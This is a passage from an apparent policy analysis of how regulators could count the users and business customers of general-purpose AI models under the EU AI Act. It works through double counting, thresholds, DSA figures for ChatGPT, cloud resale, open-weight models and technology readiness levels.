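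Röttger and colleagues reject surveys because a regulator would have to question a large sample across the EU every month, and because many users could not name the model they are using. The second problem rules surveys out if the regulator needs figures for a particular version of a model. It matters less for products and families of models, and Röttger and colleagues accept that a survey might give reasonable estimates for those.

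DuckDuckGo already relies on surveys to count its users. It runs a search engine that does not track users and an app, Duck.ai, that gives anonymous access to several popular chatbots. According to DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*, the company estimates the total number of queries from the EU and combines it with the average number per user from survey data. Its figures for June 2026 are 22.2 million monthly users for the search engine, give or take 1.6 million, and 0.6 million for Duck.ai, give or take 618,000. The margin for Duck.ai is larger than the estimate, but it may be a misprint, since the margin six months earlier was 0.1 million. The method seems adequate for a large service but doubtful for a small one.

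The example also weakens Röttger and colleagues' premise that anyone who runs an app has a good estimate of its users or can easily get one, because a company that avoids tracking people cannot count them directly.

### Adding up the reports

Suppose that a company's model has 6.0 million registered users in the company's own app, 0.9 million unregistered addresses and 40,000 API accounts. One of those accounts belongs to another firm, whose app has 2.0 million users. The regulator would calculate

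6.0 + 0.9 + 0.04 + 2.0 = 8.94 million.

If 30% of the other app's users also use the first app, the sum counts 0.6 million people twice, and the correct total is 8.34 million.

Röttger and colleagues recognise that their method can count people twice, but judge the overall effect negligible. The example supports this judgement for API accounts. The total includes both the other firm's account and its 2.0 million users, but the account adds only one to the count. At most 40,000 people, about 0.5% of the total, could be counted twice because they use both the company's app and its API.

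People who use the same model through two companies' apps are a bigger problem. Here they make the sum 7% too high, which would matter only near a threshold. If all the other app's users also used the first app, the sum would be 29% too high. With five such apps, each with 2.0 million users and a 30% overlap with the first, it would be 22% too high, even if nobody used two of the five. There could also be further duplicates among the unregistered addresses, such as people who log in at work but not at home. Double counting may well be negligible when most people use a model through its developer's own app, but it is harder to dismiss when many popular apps share one model. Röttger and colleagues give no data on how often that happens.

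Leaving out the other app would still be worse, as a comparison with the correct total of 8.34 million shows:

| What the regulator counts | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| API accounts only | 40,000 | 99.5% too low |
| Everything the first company reports | 6.94 million | 17% too low |
| Both companies' reports, simply added | 8.94 million | 7% too high |

Adding the other app's users to the count gives a smaller error than leaving them out, as long as fewer than half of them also use the first app.

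Neither operator can see the overlap in its own records, but surveys could help estimate it because people generally know which apps they opened last month. If a survey estimated the overlap at 30%, plus or minus three percentage points, the regulator could correct the total to within about 60,000 people.

### How much use makes a user

Röttger and colleagues do not set a value for *N*. They want it higher than 1, so that one-off interactions don't count, but low enough to include casual users. A user must send more than *N* requests to be counted, so a value of 2 would mean at least three.

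The right value of *N* depends on the harm. One wrong answer about a polling station can stop someone from voting, so for that risk *N* should be 0 and everyone should count. A chatbot's political slant is unlikely to affect someone who sends it three messages a month, so a count meant to track gradual influence could use a much higher value. If a regulator uses a single figure for all purposes, it will be wrong for some of them.

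The meaning of a "request" also varies. In a chat, one question is usually one request, but a program that works through a task in steps may send a hundred requests after a single instruction. The same value of *N* therefore excludes fewer API accounts than chat users.

Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for the period *T*. A weekly count is lower because it misses many occasional users. Suppose 6 million people use an app every week and another 4 million use it once a month, on random days. The monthly count is 10 million, but the average weekly count is only about 6.9 million. The ratio between the two counts depends on how many users are occasional, so there is no fixed rate for converting one to the other.

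Röttger and colleagues say that counting only people in the EU is relatively easy. This is plausible for a consumer app, since the operator can use billing addresses or the countries of IP addresses. It will miscount some travellers and some people who use a VPN, which can make a connection appear to come from another country. Counting is harder with an API, because requests come from the customer's server. A Spanish app may run on servers in Virginia, so only the app's operator can tell where its users are.

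The wording of Annex XIII gives little guidance. Point (f) covers business users "established in the Union", but point (g) refers to "registered end-users" without naming a territory. Read literally, point (g) also excludes the 0.9 million unregistered addresses in the example, although the people using them face the same faults as registered users.

### What counts as one model

Röttger and colleagues want to count users of a particular version of a model, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), however, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training on a large amount of data that gives the model its general abilities. Everything the provider develops from that run, before or after release, is the same model. All the dated versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI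 developed from one such run would therefore be a single model, and the regulator would need the number of people who used any of them.

Adding the counts for each version can overstate or understate that number. If a provider replaces one version with another in the middle of a month, most users will appear in both counts. But if *N* is 20, someone who sends ten requests to each of three versions will appear in none of the counts, even though they sent the model 30 requests in all.

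A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that the company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. The threshold is indicative and does not apply to changes by the original provider. A hospital group that adapts a model with a little extra training would stay below it, so its doctors would presumably still be users of the original model. The Commission wrote these rules to assign legal duties, and they do not cover how to count users.

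The guidelines are not binding on providers, although the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. Outsiders may find them hard to apply because they may not be able to tell from a model's name which pre-training run it came from. The Commission acknowledges that techniques such as distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, make it difficult to decide what counts as a separate model.

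Different units suit different purposes. Someone investigating the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 would have needed the number of people who used that version during the few days it was available. To designate a model, the Commission would need a figure for the model as its guidelines define it. Product figures are the easiest to find, but they can be a poor guide to the use of any one model.

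Google's Gemini app, for example, has more than a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), but since 9 October 2026 people with free accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Google offers the more powerful Gemini 4 Argon to consumers only on its paid AI Pro and Ultra plans, and its results do not include the number of paying subscribers. The number of people who use Argon in the app is therefore at most the app's total, and probably far lower.

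Products that choose a model automatically for each request are harder still. Suppose that 10 million people each send an app 40 requests a month, and that each request has a 10% chance of going to a large model instead of a small one. The large model's user count then depends almost entirely on *N*:

| Value of *N* | Share of people who count | Users of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 9.85 million |
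| 4 | 37% | 3.7 million |
| 10 | 0.15% | 15,000 |

Real users differ much more than this, so the numbers would fall less steeply. But the operator could also change the count by sending more or fewer requests to the large model, even if its users stayed the same.

### What companies publish

The companies behind the largest assistants publish user figures but choose their own definitions. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item citing Bloomberg. The weekly figure had been 900 million in February. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry saying the rise from 1 billion to 1.2 billion took only two months, so a published figure can be well out of date within a quarter.

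Google publishes monthly figures for Gemini, but news reports can easily omit the period when they repeat them. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) mentions only "1 billion users", whereas the company's presentation, which Rijo consulted, specifies monthly active users. ChatGPT's lead is probably larger than the gap between the two headline numbers, because ChatGPT's number is weekly and its monthly count must be at least as high.

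Google also has AI Mode, a chatbot-like form of its search engine. Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* put AI Mode's users at over 1 billion a month in July 2026. Adding these to the Gemini app's users would give more than 2 billion, but if everyone who used one also used the other, the number of different people would be only about half that. This double counting would be much larger than in the worked example, although Google could remove much of it by matching signed-in users' accounts. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, also reports that AI Mode, ordinary search and AI Overviews, another AI feature of Google Search, are becoming one product. Such a merger could greatly increase a product's user count without any change in what people do.

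The table also lists two figures that companies published under the Digital Services Act. The ChatGPT search figure comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Product | Latest figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion (December 2026) | Weekly users worldwide | DoNews |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion (third quarter of 2026) | Monthly users worldwide | Rijo |
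| AI Mode in Google Search | Over 1 billion (July 2026) | Monthly users worldwide | Free Press Journal |
| ChatGPT search | 185.6 million (April to September 2026) | Average monthly users of the search features in the EU | OpenAI |
| Duck.ai | 0.6 million (June 2026) | Estimated average monthly users in the EU, from queries with web search | DuckDuckGo |

None of these numbers is a count of the users of one model. Dividing 185.6 million by 1.2 billion also doesn't give the EU's share of ChatGPT's users, because the first number is monthly and covers only search, while the second is weekly and covers all of ChatGPT.

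### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The figures published under the Digital Services Act have some advantages over the companies' own, because they cover only the EU, follow a legal definition and appear at least every six months. But the definition is broad. Gülen (2025) explains in *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe* that a "monthly active recipient" is anyone who engages with the service at least once in the period. The count therefore includes one-off users, whom Röttger and colleagues would leave out.

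ChatGPT's search function had 11.2 million such users in the six months to October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, just below the Act's threshold of 45 million. GDN Online reported 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. By the time of the designation, OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). The latest figure, 185.6 million, is more than four times the threshold. Since each figure is an average over six months of growth, the number at the end of each period was probably higher.

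The Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, eleven months after the end of the first period in which ChatGPT's user count exceeded the threshold. The Commission also had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was, so the count alone was not enough. Its spokesman told reporters that language models needed analysis on a "case-by-case basis", according to GDN Online.

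In early December 2026 the designation is in place, but its extra duties do not yet apply. The companies have four months, until January 2027, to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Stanciuc reported an earlier deadline, the end of November.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that only some of ChatGPT's EU users use search, and that the chatbot can answer without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", but its decision does not appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. It is not known whether the Commission will ever designate the chat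 function separately.

For the AI Act, the published figure gives at best a rough minimum for the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT. It does not show how many people chat without searching, or which model answers them. OpenAI warns that it calculated the figure only to comply with the Digital Services Act and that nobody should use it for other purposes.

### Agents and intensity of use

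Counts of people work best when each user accounts for roughly one person's worth of use. AI agents weaken the link between the number of users and the amount of use, because a single account can run them on thousands of tasks at once, day and night.

Some accounts were already using models very heavily in 2025. According to CRN Asia's *Google’s CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*, nearly 150 Google Cloud customers had each processed about a trillion tokens in twelve months. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, typically a short word or part of a longer one. Someone who asks ten questions a day, with each question and its answer together using 1,000 tokens, uses about 3.7 million tokens a year. Each of these customers therefore processed about as much text as 270,000 such people, but a count of API accounts may include it as a single user.

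Intensity of use can also grow much faster than the number of users. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the Gemini app's monthly users rose by 54%, according to Rijo. Over the same period, traffic through Google's APIs more than quadrupled, from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. The two figures cover different customers, so we can't use them to calculate how much more each person used Gemini. But someone who followed only the app's user count would have missed most of the growth in the use of Google's models.

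Suppose that 400 of the 40,000 API accounts in the worked example each run 50,000 agent tasks a day, or 20 million in total. If each of the 8.34 million users had one conversation a day, there would be more than twice as many of these tasks as conversations. Removing all 400 accounts would lower the user count by only 0.005%.

Agents also make it harder to say who counts as a user. If a shop's agent answers emails from 100,000 customers, those customers interact with a model directly, because they give it input and get a response. But they have no account with the shop's AI supplier and may not know they are writing to a machine. The shop would have to count them, and the procedure has no obvious category for people who use neither an app nor an API.

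A regulator could therefore collect measures of intensity alongside the number of users:

| Measure | Main use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Comparing the total load on a model from month to month | A new version that writes longer answers raises the number even if people ask for nothing more |
| Tasks | Estimating how often a fault will occur, if its rate per task is known | Operators may divide the same work into one task or fifty |
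| Hours of agent work | Showing how long agents act without a person checking them | Faster hardware does the same work in fewer hours |

Another option is to count requests, and companies already publish some of these counts. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, reports that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search queries as Google, if every question that sends it to the web counts as a search. Other traffic data did not match this figure. Market researchers also estimate each assistant's share of use. Rijo cites Comscore figures in which ChatGPT's share of prompts to seven assistants in the US fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers were growing strongly that year, so an assistant can gain users while its share of use falls. Comscore did not disclose the size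 of its panels or its margins of error.

Tokens would be the easiest measure to add to the monthly reports, because companies that sell API access to models commonly charge by the token and so have to record them. Tasks and hours would need an agreed definition first. For a regulator worried about agents, the most informative figure might be the share of all tokens used by the largest 1% of accounts. If that share is high, the number of users is a poor measure of how much work the model is doing.

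## Counting business customers

Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. This phrase can be read in several ways, and the resulting counts for a single model can differ more than thirtyfold, even though firms seem easier to count than people because they sign contracts, pay invoices and appear in public registers.

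### What the phrase could mean

The Act defines neither "registered" nor "business user". It does define "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use, whether for money or free, which suggests that an offer may be enough. If so, a cloud platform that added a model to its catalogue might make it available to 40,000 European businesses before any of them had tried it. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, a legal summary, paraphrases the condition as a model that "has" 10,000 registered business users, which sounds more like a count of actual customers.

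The phrase also has no time limit. A firm that signed up two years ago and never logged in again is still registered, and the model was available to it.

A firm may be registered with the model's provider, with a cloud platform that resells the model, or only with the maker of an app that runs on it. A hospital group might be one firm with 12 accounts and 3,000 seats (individual logins that an employer pays for). A freelance translator may pay for an ordinary consumer subscription and use it only for work, so the provider has no record of a business customer. It can also be hard to tell which customers are "established in the Union". If an American bank signs a contract in New York that covers its Dublin subsidiary, the provider may see one American customer.

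Suppose a provider has sold a model directly to 6,000 EU firms, 4,500 of which used it in the past year. The 6,000 firms hold 9,000 accounts with 150,000 seats. A cloud platform offers the same model to 40,000 other EU firms, and 1,200 of those used it.

| What the Commission counts | Result | At least 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct customers that used the model in the past year | 4,500 | No |
| Direct and cloud customers that used it in the past year | 5,700 | No |
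| Firms registered with the provider | 6,000 | No |
| Accounts with the provider | 9,000 | No |
| Firms to which the provider or the platform offers the model | 46,000 | Yes |
| Seats | 150,000 | Yes |

The second row is probably the most sensible reading. If offering a model to businesses were enough, nearly every model in a large cloud catalogue would be presumed to have a high impact, including models that nobody uses. Counting seats fits the wording badly, because an employee is not a business. But the second row's reading requires data from both the provider and the cloud platform, and the Act does not oblige the platform to report its customers to the provider.

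### Where the figure came from

The figure of 10,000 business users almost certainly comes from the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which regulates "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses need in order to reach customers. Under Article 3, the Commission presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. The service must have met both thresholds in each of the last three years, and the company must offer it in at least three member states. The company must also have had an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of those years or have a market value of at least €75 billion.

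The figure for business users entered the AI Act late in the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Council's Presidency dated 28 November 2023, set out a compromise for the next round of talks with the Parliament. It proposed two numerical thresholds for models with systemic risk: 10^26 operations of training computation (ten times the figure in the final Act) and 10,000 registered business users. Its proposed rules for models include no counterpart to the 45 million end users, and the note gives no reason for choosing 10,000.

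In the Presidency's text, a significant impact on the market through reach was a separate ground for classification. A provider whose model had 10,000 business users would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks, and could then have argued that its model was an exception. In the final Act, reach is only one of the Annex XIII criteria. This history probably explains why Recital 111 still describes reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, which fits the structure of the Presidency's draft better than that of the adopted articles.

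The figure is much less clearly defined in the AI Act than in the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act replaces "yearly active" with "registered", omits the second threshold, and has no equivalent of the earlier act's annex on how to count users.

### How the Digital Markets Act counts

The Digital Markets Act defines a business user as a person or firm that uses a platform commercially or professionally "in the course of providing goods or services to end users". Any other user, including a company, is an end user. A shop that sells through an online marketplace is therefore a business user, while a law firm that buys printer paper there is an end user.

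The distinction suits a marketplace, which has separate groups of sellers and buyers, but most AI models do not have these two groups. A software company that builds a model into an app for its customers fits the definition well, but a manufacturer that uses the same model to summarise its own meetings does not obviously fit. If the AI Act's term had the same meaning, many firms that buy chatbot subscriptions for their staff might not count.

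The annex to the law counts each business user once a year, however often it uses the service. The unit is normally the business account, so a company with 40 accounts counts 40 times. Where a service has no business accounts, the platform counts undertakings instead, and the law defines an undertaking as a whole group of linked companies. The annex also specifies, for each type of service, what makes a business user active:

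| Service | Who counts during the year |
|---|---|
| Online marketplaces and similar services | Businesses that listed an item or concluded a transaction |
| Search engines | Businesses whose websites are in the index |
| Operating systems | Developers who published, updated or offered software for the system |
| Virtual assistants | Developers who offered an app or function through the assistant |
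| Cloud computing | Businesses that provided cloud services hosted on the platform |

The threshold of 10,000 business users is much harder to reach for some services than for others. A bakery counts as a business user of a search engine if its website is in the index, even if the baker has never used the search engine, so almost any general search engine will reach the threshold. A virtual assistant reaches it only if 10,000 developers have each built something for it. The law has no category for AI models, so anyone applying its method to them would first have to choose between these rules.

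Companies can also change their own counts. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), which reviews the Digital Markets Act, describes how Meta asked in March 2024 for Marketplace, its classified advertising service, to be freed from the Act's rules. Meta had removed business users so that only consumers would trade there. In April 2025 the Commission concluded that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024, and the service lost its designation.

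Meta had at least changed who used the service, but an AI provider might be able to lower its count without changing how people use its model. If the Commission counted only firms registered with the provider, a provider with 12,000 business customers could move the smallest 3,000 to a reseller. It would then have 9,001 customers, including the reseller, while the same 12,000 firms went on using the model.

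### How selective the figure is

A threshold of 10,000 business customers is useful only if it separates widely used models from the rest. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is about 0.03% of them. But most EU businesses are tiny and many do not use AI, so it makes more sense to compare the threshold with the number of businesses that do.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms every year. The share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI was 8.1% in 2023 and 20% in 2025, according to *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of the results by the Italian telecoms company Gruppo TIM. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports a share of 13.5% for 2024.

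Suppose the survey represents 1.5 million firms, which is roughly right. About 120,000 of them used AI in 2023, when the Presidency proposed its threshold, so a model would have needed one in twelve of those firms as customers to reach the threshold of 10,000. By 2025, about 300,000 firms used AI, and one in thirty was enough. The share of AI-using firms needed to reach the unchanged threshold had fallen by 60% in two years.

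It has probably become easier still. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year. Finland was already well above the EU average, so its growth is a poor forecast for the EU, but it shows how quickly a 2025 figure can go out of date.

These calculations make the threshold look lower than it is, because Eurostat defines AI broadly. Its definition covers computer vision, speech recognition and machine learning as well as language generation, according to CDE Almería's *8% of EU enterprises used AI technologies in 2023*. A factory that inspects bottles with a specialised camera system counts as an AI user even if it has never used a general-purpose model. In 2024, only 5.4% of firms used AI to generate written or spoken language and 6.9% used it to analyse text, according to EU Reporter's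 *Artificial intelligence*. If only the firms generating language used general-purpose models, there were about 81,000 of them, and a model would have needed one in eight to reach the threshold.

Any model that a major company sells directly to businesses across the EU could plausibly reach 10,000 of them. The customer totals that AI companies announce don't show whether a model has done so, because they usually cover the whole world and all of a company's models together. The threshold seems more likely to miss models that reach businesses through a few large intermediaries than to include too many models.

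### Two models with very different customers

Suppose Model A has 10,000 subscribers in the EU, all of them self-employed. Model B has only 50 business customers, but each is a software vendor that sells 2,000 firms a product built on the model. If no firm buys from more than one vendor, Model B reaches 100,000 firms.

Model A meets the threshold exactly, while Model B has 0.5% of the required number of business users. Yet a fault in Model B could affect ten times as many firms as one in Model A. The borrowed counting rules would not help much either. Under the Digital Markets Act's rule for virtual assistants, which counts developers, Model B would still have 50 business users and Model A would have none.

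To compare other measures, assume that each subscriber to Model A pays €20 a month, each vendor pays the provider of Model B €40,000 a month, and the firms that buy the vendors' products employ 20 people on average.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Registered business customers | 10,000 | 50 |
| Seats sold by the provider | 10,000 | 0 |
| Monthly payments to the provider | €200,000 | €2 million |
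| Firms reached, excluding the vendors | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| People working at those firms | 10,000 | 2 million |

The most direct remedy is to count downstream customers by having each vendor report how many EU firms use products that contain the model. Duplicates would be easier to remove than they are for people, because a regulator could match firms' public registration numbers and tax numbers. Removing them may not be necessary, because the 50 vendors have 100,000 customers between them, and the number of different firms can fall below 10,000 only if the average firm buys from more than ten vendors.

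The burden falls mainly on the vendors, whose customer lists are valuable secrets. They could report only totals when the result is far from the threshold, and give a list to an independent auditor when it is close. Some of their customers will be software companies with their own customers, so the regulator also needs a rule for how far down the chain to count. It would need another rule for products that use several models. If a vendor sends 95% of requests to one model and 5% to another, its 2,000 customers have technically used both. A regulator could exempt small vendors, as Röttger and colleagues would exempt small operators.

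Weighting firms by size or sector keeps a bank with 50,000 employees from counting the same as a one-person shop, but it does not replace counting downstream firms. If each of Model B's 50 vendors had 200 employees and the regulator weighted direct customers by number of staff, Model B would score 10,000, the same as Model A, and the 100,000 downstream firms would still be left out. Sector weights also require someone to decide how much more a hospital should count than a hairdresser. A regulator could avoid that by publishing separate counts for a few critical sectors, such as hospitals, banks and power companies, though providers would then have to record each customer's sector.

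Counting seats works for chatbot subscriptions but not for APIs, which have none. Spending is a better measure in this example because it puts Model B ahead by a factor of ten and auditors can check it against invoices. But if the provider halved its prices and use stayed the same, spending would fall by half. Spending also understates the use of cheap models, which often spread fastest, and is hard to separate out when AI is bundled into an office suite or a cloud contract. For a quick first check, a regulator could use spending to find the providers with a few very large API customers, then ask only those customers how many firms they serve.

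The European Commission could still find that Model B has a high impact, because Annex XIII makes that finding easier above 10,000 business users but does not forbid it below that number. The Digital Markets Act has a similar route for services that miss its thresholds. Under that route, the Commission can consider factors such as how hard it is to switch, and it says it has opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services this way.

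### Resale through cloud platforms

Cloud platforms complicate the count because they sell models that other companies developed. Röttger and colleagues give the example of Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's customers can use Anthropic's Claude. A firm that uses Claude this way has its account with Amazon. Anthropic may know a good deal about the firm or very little, depending on Anthropic's contract with Amazon.

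If the regulator counted only Anthropic's own accounts, it would miss these firms. If it added Amazon's figure to Anthropic's, it would double-count any firm that buys from both, perhaps one for its programmers and the other for its office staff. Matching tax numbers would solve this too. Sales through several steps are harder to count. For example, a cloud platform might sell access to a software company, which sells an app to an accountancy firm, which uses it to prepare the books of 300 clients. The accountancy firm is a business user of the model on any reasonable definition. Its clients are probably not, since they never use the model themselves, although an error could end up in all their accounts.

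A platform can also sell access to a model without the developer's involvement, as Replicate does with Meta's open-weight Llama models. The host is then better placed to report the business users, because it has accounts and payment records that the developer may not have.

### Open-weight models

A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers may leave no customer record. The Act's wording can then be read in two opposite ways. Publishing a model on a public website makes it available to every business in the EU, so on one reading every open-weight model would pass the threshold on the day of its release. On the other, the number of registered business users could stay at zero indefinitely, because no business has to register.

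The best recent evidence of how much use a register would miss comes from the United States. The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) reported in November that American firms already used Chinese open-weight models widely across the economy, but that much of this use was "hard to track". A firm can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing where it came from.

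Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the US. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so a list of Alibaba's paying customers would not reveal any of this use.

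The second company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor. It built its model Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. Until then, Cursor's business customers had no way of knowing that they were using a descendant of Moonshot's model. If Anysphere retrained the base model enough to make Composer 2 a new model under the European Commission's guidelines, Composer 2's count of business users would presumably start from zero, even if it had inherited faults from Moonshot's model.

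DoorDash, a food delivery company, is the most useful case for designing a count because it had to decide what counted as use. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company then reported 25 model families that it had deployed in a "non-trivial" way, meaning with at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. A cut-off like this excludes brief experiments, but it can also exclude a lot of real work on a cheap model. If a small model costs $0.50 per million tokens to run, $5,000 pays for 10 billion tokens, about as much text as 2,700 people would use in a year if each asked ten questions a day. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar cut-off excludes more use.

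The two committee chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and critical infrastructure, and they chose cases that support their argument. They describe the three companies as illustrative, and three cases cannot show how many firms use these models. Download counts cannot show this either. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the past year. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* mentions more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face that developers have derived from Qwen. A regulator might have to trace all of these, though many may have no business users.

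Two developments could make such use easier to see. The chairs note in their foreword that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, which would at least give developers a list of their biggest users. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. If vendors had to supply one, a firm could find out which models it was using, and a regulator could add up the results across firms. This would work only if vendors knew what was in the components they bought.

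### Why surveys of business adoption disagree

Surveys reach firms that appear in no provider's records, so they are an obvious check on company figures. They also produce very different results.

| Survey | Firms covered | What counts as use | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with at least ten workers | AI technologies, including specialised ones | 20% |
| Statistics Finland, spring 2026 | Finnish firms | AI technologies | 55% |
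| Eurobarometer, October 2026 | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap European firms | AI or algorithmic management | 42% |

The result from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, is twice as high as Eurostat's, and the wording probably explains part of the gap. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* describes the subject as "artificial intelligence or algorithmic management". Algorithmic management is software that helps managers assign tasks, plan shifts or judge performance. Only some of it uses AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), so a restaurant with ordinary shift-planning software might answer yes. Most of the firms that answered yes described their use as limited and experimental. Eurobarometer's results are also about a year newer, so some of the difference may be real growth.

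Firm size also matters. Statistics Finland found that 83% of firms with at least 100 employees used AI, against 55% of all the firms it covered. Suppose that 10% of a country's firms are large and half of these use AI, while only 10% of the small firms do. The share of firms using AI is then 14%, but if the large firms employ 60% of the workforce, 34% of workers are at a firm that uses AI. A headline about "business adoption" could correctly report either figure. Eurostat's survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, so it would not count any of Model A's subscribers.

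The period and purpose specified in a survey question can also change the answers. When the US Census Bureau began asking about AI in 2023, it asked whether a business had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. A factory that used a chatbot only for its accounts could truthfully have answered no, as could a consultancy that had last used one a month earlier.

Payment data do not depend on how a survey question is worded. Companies that issue corporate cards can see which of their customers pay an AI company and how that changes from month to month. But they cannot see the use of free accounts, downloaded models or AI features included in other software. Their customers may also be younger or more technical than the average firm. Payment records show who received the money but not what it bought. A payment to Amazon, for example, could be for Claude, another company's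 model or data storage.

None of these measures identifies which model a firm uses. Eurostat asks about types of technology, and many firms could not answer a more precise question. In 2021, 53% of the EU firms that used AI had bought ready-made commercial software or systems, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). That was before ChatGPT, so the share may be different now. Like Model B's 100,000 downstream users, these firms know the name of the product but not the name of the model, which the vendor knows.

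A statistical office could ask firms which AI products they use, then ask the makers of those products which models the products contain. The survey would not have to be enormous. If 10,000 of 1.5 million firms use a certain model, a random sample of 10,000 firms should include about 67 users. The margin of error would be about 16 users either way, so the estimate would be 10,000 firms, give or take 2,400. This is too rough for a model close to the threshold, but it would easily identify Model B.

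## Judging the maturity of a deployed technology

The early drafts of the Code of Practice defined technology readiness as a technology's maturity in a given application but did not explain how to measure it. Engineers have graded the maturity of new technologies for decades, and researchers have adapted their scales to AI. The scales help establish whether anyone has shown that a model works in a particular job. But a high grade doesn't always mean low risk, because people check a reliable technology less often and may give up other ways of doing the work.

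### Nine levels of readiness

NASA developed technology readiness levels to plan its projects, and the European Commission later adapted them for research funding. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), written for the Joint Research Centre, applies the nine levels of the EU version to AI. To rate a technology, an assessor compares the evidence about it with a list of conditions for each level. The last column below shows how these conditions apply to a hypothetical product that writes hospital discharge letters.

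| Level | Definition | Evidence for the discharge-letter product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Published research on how models summarise text |
| 2 | Concept formulated | A paper study suggesting that a model could write the letters |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | Experiments on a small set of representative records |
| 4 | Validated in the laboratory | The main parts work together in a simplified setting |
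| 5 | Validated in a relevant environment | The parts work together in a simulated hospital system |
| 6 | Demonstrated in a relevant environment | A prototype handles realistic records on a large scale in the simulation |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in operation | The prototype writes letters in a real hospital |
| 8 | Complete and qualified | The final version works as expected and has its licences |
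| 9 | Proven in operation | Hospitals use the final version in their ordinary work |

None of the nine levels sets a maximum error rate. Level 9 requires that the system is in use and that the idea behind it has worked "successfully", but the assessor decides what counts as success. A generous assessor could put a popular chatbot at level 9 for medical advice because millions of people ask it about their health, even if nobody has measured how often it is wrong. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accept that a technology can lose its level. If general use reveals flaws or safety problems that force the maker to withdraw the system, the assessor should reconsider the rating.

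### Narrow and general uses

The same technology can be ready for a narrow job but far from ready for a broad one. Driverless trains run on some underground lines but may not be ready for ordinary railways. Robot vacuum cleaners reached level 9 because they only clean floors. A robot that also picked things up, dusted the shelves and put everything back would be at a much lower level.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore divide each technology into levels of generality, each of which includes everything in the level below. At each level of generality, they find the most advanced company or research team, rate its work on the nine-level scale, and ask outside specialists to check the result. Where the evidence is unclear, they give a range. Their ratings for virtual assistants, such as Siri and Alexa, fall steeply as the job becomes more general:

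| What the assistant can do | Readiness in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Answer predetermined written questions in one field | 9 |
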